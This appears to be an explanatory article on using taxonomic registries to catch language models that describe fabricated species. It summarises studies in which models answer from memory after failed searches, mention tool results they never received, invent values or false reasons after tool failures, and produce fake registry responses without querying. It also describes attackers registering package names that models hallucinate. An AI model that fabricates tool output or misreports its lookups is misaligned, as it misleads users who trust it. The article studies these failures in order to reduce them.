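Assume that fabricated names never match anything. A queried name can then be missing in two ways. It is fabricated with probability f, and in that case it is always missing. Or it is real, with probability 1 − f, and the registry lacks it, with probability 1 − c. The chance that a missing name is fabricated is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

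P(fabricated | not found) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c)).

For example, if people look up 20,000 names and 5% are fabricated, there are 1,000 fabricated names and 19,000 real ones.

| Real names in the registry (c) | Fabricated names not found | Real names not found | Chance that a missing name is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,000 | 16,720 | 6% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 3,800 | 21% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 51% |
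| 99.5% | 1,000 | 95 | 91% |

If a registry has 95% of the real names, a name missing from it is about as likely to be real as fabricated. Raising coverage to 99.5% removes nine-tenths of the real names from the "not found" group, so a missing name is then much more likely to be fabricated.

The first two rows are roughly realistic. The 12% comes from the rough comparison between ZooBank and BioNames, and the 80% from the Catalogue of Life (2024), which estimated that it included "just over 80%" of known species. But c depends on which names people look up. Most everyday questions are probably about familiar species, which registries are more likely to include, so their c could be well above 80%. It would be lower for questions about new species. Misspelled real names also reduce c if the search can't find them.

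The 5% is only an example, and f matters as much as c. In a test where half the names are fabricated, a registry with 95% coverage would give

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%.

In such a test, a name that the lookup doesn't find is almost certainly fake, but when only one name in twenty is fake, a missing name is about as likely to be real as fake. A program that treats every missing name as fabricated could do very well in the test and still reject many real species in ordinary use.

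Searching a second registry helps if it has names that the first one lacks. If two registries each lacked 5% of the real names, and the gaps were independent, only 0.25% would be missing from both. In practice, registries copy from one another, so their gaps overlap. For example, searching GBIF's copy of ZooBank after searching ZooBank itself adds almost nothing.

Fuzzy matching can link fabricated names to real ones, so the assumption that fabricated names never match is also too optimistic. If 10% of them matched, the 51% in the table would fall only to 49%, but the program would accept 100 fabricated names as real.

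Failed requests do more damage when a program counts them as missing names. If a registry holds 99.5% of the real names but refuses one request in ten at random, the program would fail to find about 1,986 real names, compared with 95 with no refusals, and the chance that a missing name is fabricated would fall from 91% to 33%. If the registry refused every request, as ZooBank did with the consultancy's program, all 20,000 names would appear to be missing, and the chance that a missing name is fabricated would be 5%, the same as before the lookup.

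## Letting a model consult a registry before it answers

A model that looks up a name in a taxonomic registry before it answers should be less likely to describe a species that doesn't exist, but how much less likely is unknown. The direct test is to give the same model the same fabricated names with and without access to the registry, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

The nearest thing is a remark about web search in *PhantomBench*. Jung and Gonen noticed that recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search the web before answering, and that this often helps them abstain on invented things, probably because the search finds no page about them. They give no measurements, and they list three reasons why search isn't enough:

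- A search for a rare real term may find a few pages, but the model can still make things up because it learned so little about the term in training.
- Search may work less well in languages other than English. If it finds too few pages, the model may abstain on things that exist.
- Many organisations can't let a model search, for reasons of privacy, safety or cost. They include some of the places where errors matter most, such as health care and national security.

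A registry would help with the language problem, because a binomial is the same in every language. An organisation that can't allow web searches could also keep a copy of a registry on its own computers, although the copy would go out of date. But a registry would do little to help a model answer questions about rare species, because it can confirm an obscure beetle's name but rarely records what the beetle eats.

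### What models do when a search finds nothing

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this process by comparing models with and without web search in 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Outside programming, a claim counted as hallucinated if its cited source was wrong or didn't support it. The hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from about 60% without search to about 30% with it. However, the conversations were about real subjects, and models often cited a suitable source and then added details that it didn't contain.

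For a fabricated name, the model's response to a failed search matters most. Most search tools hide the failure by returning the closest passages they have, even if none is relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested a tool that reports the failure instead. For 557 questions, they blocked every passage that contained the answer from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The models then received either irrelevant passages or a message that the search had found no reliable results. The figures below are percentages for six of the seven models, averaged over the two sets of questions.

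| Model | Abstained after irrelevant passages | Abstained after "no reliable results" | Wrong answers after "no reliable results" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 94 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 57 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | 1 | 94 |

The Qwen models nearly always abstained when the tool reported a failure. The two strongest models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, answered from memory instead and were right 39% of the time. Answering from memory can be useful when the question is about something real, but a model has no memory of a fabricated species, so any description would be wrong. The experiment can't show whether Opus would still answer about a fabricated species, because the questions were about subjects that Wikipedia covers, where Opus had some reason to rely on its memory.

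Search-R1 is a small model trained to search. After each failed search it tried again, then usually answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning mentioned a finding that the tool never returned. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, blame the usual training of search models, which rewards correct answers but doesn't penalise made-up ones when the search fails. They changed the reward to account for abstention. Precision rose by up to 10.3 percentage points, with slightly fewer correct answers.

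The wording of the message also mattered. Haiku abstained just under half the time when the tool returned an empty list, 57% of the time when it explained the failure, and 81% when it also suggested answering "unknown". But when the tool returned the usual irrelevant passages with a warning that they might not be relevant, Haiku abstained only 29% of the time, about as often as with no warning. Higher-rank matches may cause the same problem. When GBIF returns the genus *Penapis* for *Penapis lusitanica*, the model receives several facts about a bee and one short code showing that the species wasn't found, and many models would probably use the facts and overlook the code.

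Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, ruled out answers from memory by asking about fictional bank accounts, patients and flights. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of 688 replies, the model either made up a value, passed on an unusable one as the answer, or gave a false reason for not having one. The rate depended mostly on how the tool reported the problem:

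| Tool's response | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error | 0% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The condition in the middle row is closest to a registry that has no record of a name. Seven of the 86 replies there were dishonest, although the prompt included an instruction to base the answer on what the tool returned. Every condition used a tool, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the model would have done without one. It does suggest a simple improvement, because the overall rate of dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when Sethi and colleagues added a sentence requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer.

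### Animal names from nineteenth-century Württemberg

In *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg's 19th-century fauna*, Teich, Escobari and Rehbein (2026) combine a taxonomic registry with a language model, but they use old names instead of fabricated ones. Between 1824 and 1886, the statistical office of the Kingdom of Württemberg, in southern Germany, published descriptions of the kingdom's 64 districts, with chapters on the local animals. Teich and colleagues set out to link each animal in those chapters to its GBIF record.

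The names vary a great deal. One volume calls the fire salamander "der Erdmolch", another "der gefleckte Salamander", and a third gives only *Salamandra maculosa*. GPT-4o extracted the names from the text and found about 93% of the animals that a person had marked in a sample. The linking then took up to three steps:

1. A program looked up the German and scientific names in a local copy of GBIF data.
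2. If it found nothing, a language model read the passage and proposed a modern scientific name.
3. The program looked up the proposed name in GBIF.

The researchers avoided GBIF's search for common names because it matches any text in a record. A search for "Bär", German for "bear", can return species described by the botanist Johannes Bär.

An expert tried to work out the right answers for 300 randomly chosen cases but couldn't settle 27 (9%). In one, the 1858 volume on Freudenstadt lists "den Schaumwurm (Cercopis spumaria)". Teich and colleagues identify the scientific name as a synonym of *Philaenus spumarius*, the meadow spittlebug, but neither that synonym nor the German name appears in GBIF or any other source they know of. They left all 27 cases out of the accuracy figures.

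| Method | Cases with a result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup alone | 60.9% | 92.0% |
| Lookup, then Llama 3.1 | 100% | 83.0% |
| Lookup, then GPT-4o | 100% | 80.7% |
| Lookup, then Gemma 2 | 100% | 77.0% |

Out of every 100 names, lookup alone links about 56 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and finds no result for the other 39. Adding Llama 3.1 brings the totals to 83 correct and 17 incorrect. The model therefore links about 27 of the 39 names that lookup couldn't find correctly (about 69%) and 12 incorrectly.

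A historian might well accept that trade, and the researchers published both versions of the dataset so that users can choose. It would be a bad trade for fabricated names, because the model always proposed a plausible animal and would probably link an invented name to a real species. The final lookup wouldn't catch this. In one error, the model linked the bean goose, *Anser fabalis*, to the greylag goose, *Anser anser*, which has its own valid GBIF record.

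The study therefore measures how well the method resolves old names for real animals. It can't show whether the method would reject a fabricated name, because the test didn't include any. The 27 unsettled cases are still relevant, because even a specialist sometimes answered "I can't tell", and the combined method had no way to give that answer.

Results also varied by animal group. With Llama 3.1, the method linked 87% of birds correctly but only 48% of insects. The test had only 23 insects, so the insect figure is rough, but it matters because most of the obscure species are insects.

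### Lookups that never happened

In the Württemberg study, a program queried the registry and the model only filled the gaps. In *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL*, Soares, Saraiva and colleagues (2025) let the model do the querying. They used GPT-4 with a browsing plugin to search GBIF for 14 animals important to Brazilian agriculture and convert the results into a standard format for classifications.

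This worked well with short lists. GPT-4 reported that five of the names were synonyms, including the fish *Prochilodus scrofa*, whose accepted name in GBIF is *Prochilodus lineatus*. GPT-4 first failed to find three of the fish because the researchers had copied their names from a vocabulary that capitalised the epithets, as in "Prochilodus Cearensis". The same query succeeded with a lowercase *c*. A model that accepted the first result could have told a user that a real fish didn't exist.

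When Soares and colleagues submitted the whole list at once, GPT-4 gave some species identifiers that don't exist in GBIF and attached real identifiers to the wrong names. It was much more accurate when they submitted no more than three names at a time.

OpenAI later withdrew the plugin. In March 2025 the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0. Both models produced text in the format of a GBIF response, but the identifiers were wrong and neither model identified *Prochilodus scrofa* as a synonym. Neither appears to have contacted GBIF. A fake response is worse for a user than an answer without a lookup, because it looks like evidence.

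The researchers had ChatGPT write a program that queries GBIF directly. The program handled 73 of 74 plant names in two and a half minutes, failing only on a wheat-rye hybrid whose name was in an unusual format. When ChatGPT checked the same list from memory, it called the palm *Euterpe edulis* a synonym of *Euterpe oleracea*, although GBIF accepts both species. This is a small example of using a registry to correct a model, but both species are real, so it doesn't show a registry catching an invented name.

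Another recent system puts the checks in a program. Jeff Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction across Tropical Plants*, used a language model to extract traits such as size and toxicity from descriptions of about 410,000 species. The "registry" in the title is a list of 39 permitted traits, not of names. The program accepts a trait only if it fits the list and the model supplies a supporting quotation that appears word for word in the description.

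| Outcome | Share of possible entries |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 53.0% |
| Left blank by the model | 37.5% |
| Rejected because the quotation wasn't in the description | 9.5% |
| Rejected because the trait or value wasn't on the list | 0.09% |

The check on quotations rejected about a hundred times as many entries as the check against the list. Models are evidently good at producing entries in the right form, as they are with binomials, but much less reliable at supporting them with accurate quotations. However, another language model wrote the quoted descriptions, so a quotation can be exact and still wrong, and a fabricated species with a generated description could pass every check.

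### Inventions that acquire a record

A lookup can expose a fabricated name only if nobody has added the name to the source, and anyone can add a name to the open web. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

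In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some scientists cited the papers. The material was so new that the chatbots probably found it through web search, not in their training data. If so, web search made the problem worse, because without it the models would have had no information about the disease.

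The web now has pages that explain the hoax, but a model still has to find and use them. According to Futurism, a ChatGPT response to the journal *Nature* in March 2026 described the condition as probably made up, but a response a few days later treated it as real.

Software registries have a similar weakness. Programmers install packages (ready-made pieces of code) by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were fabricated. All five models had 104 fabricated names in common.

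Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can therefore find out which names models tend to invent and publish malware under them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that a lookup catches an invented package only until someone registers its name. Such registrations seem rare so far, as Churilov found that people registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. But at least 23 of the names that models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries had removed, so the few invented names that do get registered may be the most dangerous.

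*Importing Phantoms* (2025) proposes checking packages against a list that dates from before the model's training ended. A model can't have learned about a package that didn't exist yet, so a match only in a newer list would be suspicious. This makes sense for names the model came up with, but it would be a mistake to apply it to names in a user's question, because someone who asks about a bee described last month may have just read the article.

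Adding a name to a taxonomic registry is harder than adding one to PyPI, but how much harder depends on the registry. For example, software adds names to the Catalogue of Life's extended release from other sources, so a fabricated name in any of those sources could end up in the release. A well-designed program would therefore check where a record came from as well as whether it exists.

Churilov's method for checking packages is also worth copying. It counts a name as absent only if two separate lookup methods both return a 404 code in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and it counts any other error as "unknown". This guards against brief faults but not against a registry that blocks the program for days, as ZooBank did, so the program should also look up a species known to be in the registry.

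### From a name to a reply

The tools for looking up species already exist. Zitnik Lab's *Gbif Ext Tools* documents several that let a model query GBIF. One takes a scientific name, and optionally a kingdom, and returns the match type, the confidence, the name's status and its classification. A sensible procedure built on such a tool would have five steps:

1. **Extract the name.** Keep the user's spelling for the reply, but correct obvious formatting errors, such as a capital letter in the epithet, before searching.
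2. **Query the registry.** Add the kingdom if the question makes it clear, to avoid confusing a wasp with a conifer.
3. **Check that the request worked.** If the result is an error or a 404, look up a species that the registry is known to contain.
4. **Read the result.** Compare the returned name with the query, and check its rank and status as well as the match type.
5. **Choose the reply.** The table gives a reasonable default for each result.

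| Result | Reply |
|---|---|
| Exact match to an accepted species | Answer the question |
| Exact match to a synonym | Give the accepted name, then answer |
| Fuzzy match | Ask whether the user meant the similar name |
| Several equal matches | Ask which organism the user meant |
| Higher-rank match or no match | Try another registry, then say that the species is unverified |
| Failed request | Say that the name couldn't be checked |

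The next table applies the procedure to a synonym and a fabricated epithet. The GBIF result for the fish comes from Soares and colleagues. The results for the bee are what the registries should return, not recorded responses.

| Step | "What does *Prochilodus scrofa* eat?" | "What does *Penapis lusitanica* eat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The name, with the kingdom Animalia | The name, with the kingdom Animalia |
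| Result | Exact match, synonym of *Prochilodus lineatus* | Higher-rank match to the genus *Penapis* |
| Second registry | Not needed | No species of that name |
| Reply | "The current name is *Prochilodus lineatus*", followed by what that fish eats | "I found the bee genus *Penapis*, but no species called *Penapis lusitanica*. Where did you come across the name?" |

The reply about the bee leaves open the possibility that the species exists, because a real species could be missing from both registries. The reply could also describe what other *Penapis* bees eat, as long as it made clear that this information was about the genus.

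The procedure checks only the name. GBIF can confirm that *Prochilodus lineatus* is an accepted species, but the model still has to get the fish's diet from somewhere else. Models often give wrong details about real species, as Uryu found when models listed the countries where Red List species live.

### Where the procedure breaks down

A model may never make the query. If the tool is optional, the model has to recognise that it needs help, and a familiar genus may make that less likely. Let u be the share of questions about fabricated names for which the model uses the tool. Let a₀ be its false acceptance rate when it doesn't use the tool, and a₁ the rate when it does. The overall rate is then

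(1 − u) × a₀ + u × a₁.

Suppose the model looks up 60% of the names and accepts 5% of those, but accepts half of the names it doesn't look up. The overall rate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%, and 20 of the 23 points come from names it never checked. Improving the registry would therefore barely lower the rate, but having a program look up every name would lower it a lot.

A model may also treat a weak match as proof. The tool's description could encourage this, since Zitnik Lab says the tool returns "the one authoritative match". A model that relied on that description could take a match to the genus *Penapis* as confirmation that the species exists. Software that checks citations can make the same mistake. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such software, notes that a program that looks up only an article's DOI, its permanent identifier, will accept a real DOI paired with an invented title.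 In both cases the remedy is to compare the whole record with the query.

Finally, a model may ignore the result, as Opus 5.5 and Search-R1 did when their searches failed. Asking the same model to check its answer may not help much. *Names Can Hurt* argues that, for package names, such a check is vulnerable to the same hallucinations. The required "OK" or "FAILED" worked well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a similar label might work for names. The model would have to write "accepted", "synonym", "similar name" or "not found" before answering, and a program could compare this label with the registry's response and block the reply if the two didn't match.

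### A decisive test

An experiment could settle most of this by putting the same questions to the same models under three conditions:

- **No tool.** The model answers from memory.
- **Optional tool.** The model can query a registry if it chooses.
- **Required tool.** A program looks up every name and gives the model the result before it answers.

The questions should presuppose that the species exists, as people's questions usually do. "What does X eat?" would work for animals. Mentioning a registry in the instructions might by itself make a model more likely to treat some names as false. To separate that effect from the effect of the lookup, the tester could run the no-tool condition twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a warning that some names may not be real.

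Five groups of names would cover the main situations.

| Group | Good reply | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted names | Answers | Declines to answer |
| Synonyms | Gives the accepted name and answers | Declines, or describes a different species |
| Misspellings | Suggests the right name | Describes a different species |
| Fabricated names | Says that the name is unverified | Describes the species as real |
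| Real names missing from the registry | Answers from another good source, or says that the name is unverified | Says that the species doesn't exist |

The last group is the hardest to assemble, because a tester can't easily list what a registry lacks. Chandradevan and colleagues' method offers a way round this. The tester could save a copy of the registry and delete the records of some real species, chosen at random. Those species would be as obscure, on average, as the accepted ones that remained. A saved copy would also give every model the same results and prevent faults like ZooBank's from affecting the test.

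Fabricated names should include both wholly invented names and names that combine a real genus with a new epithet, because the latter produce higher-rank matches. Each name should pass a stricter check than the single ITIS lookup in HalluLens, to keep real species out of the fabricated group.

The main measurements would be the false acceptance rate on fabricated names and the false refusal rate on answerable questions about real ones. It would also be worth recording:

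- how often the model uses the optional tool
- how often its reply contradicts the registry's result
- how often it corrects synonyms and misspellings properly
- how often it says that a real species doesn't exist
- whether its facts about real species are right.

About 400 fabricated names would be enough for a useful comparison. If a model accepted 10% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. If it accepted none, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. Because every condition would use the same names, the tester could also count how many replies improved with the lookup and how many got worse. Sethi and colleagues made this count for their added sentence and found that 92 replies improved and one got worse.

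Testing the model on real species missing from the registry would show how often the lookup leads it to reject them. Suppose requiring the lookup cut false acceptances from 60% to 5%, but the model also began telling users that half of the missing species didn't exist. The lookup would still be worthwhile for questions about well-known mammals, which registries cover almost completely, but it could do more harm than good for newly described beetles unless the model learned to say "unverified" instead.
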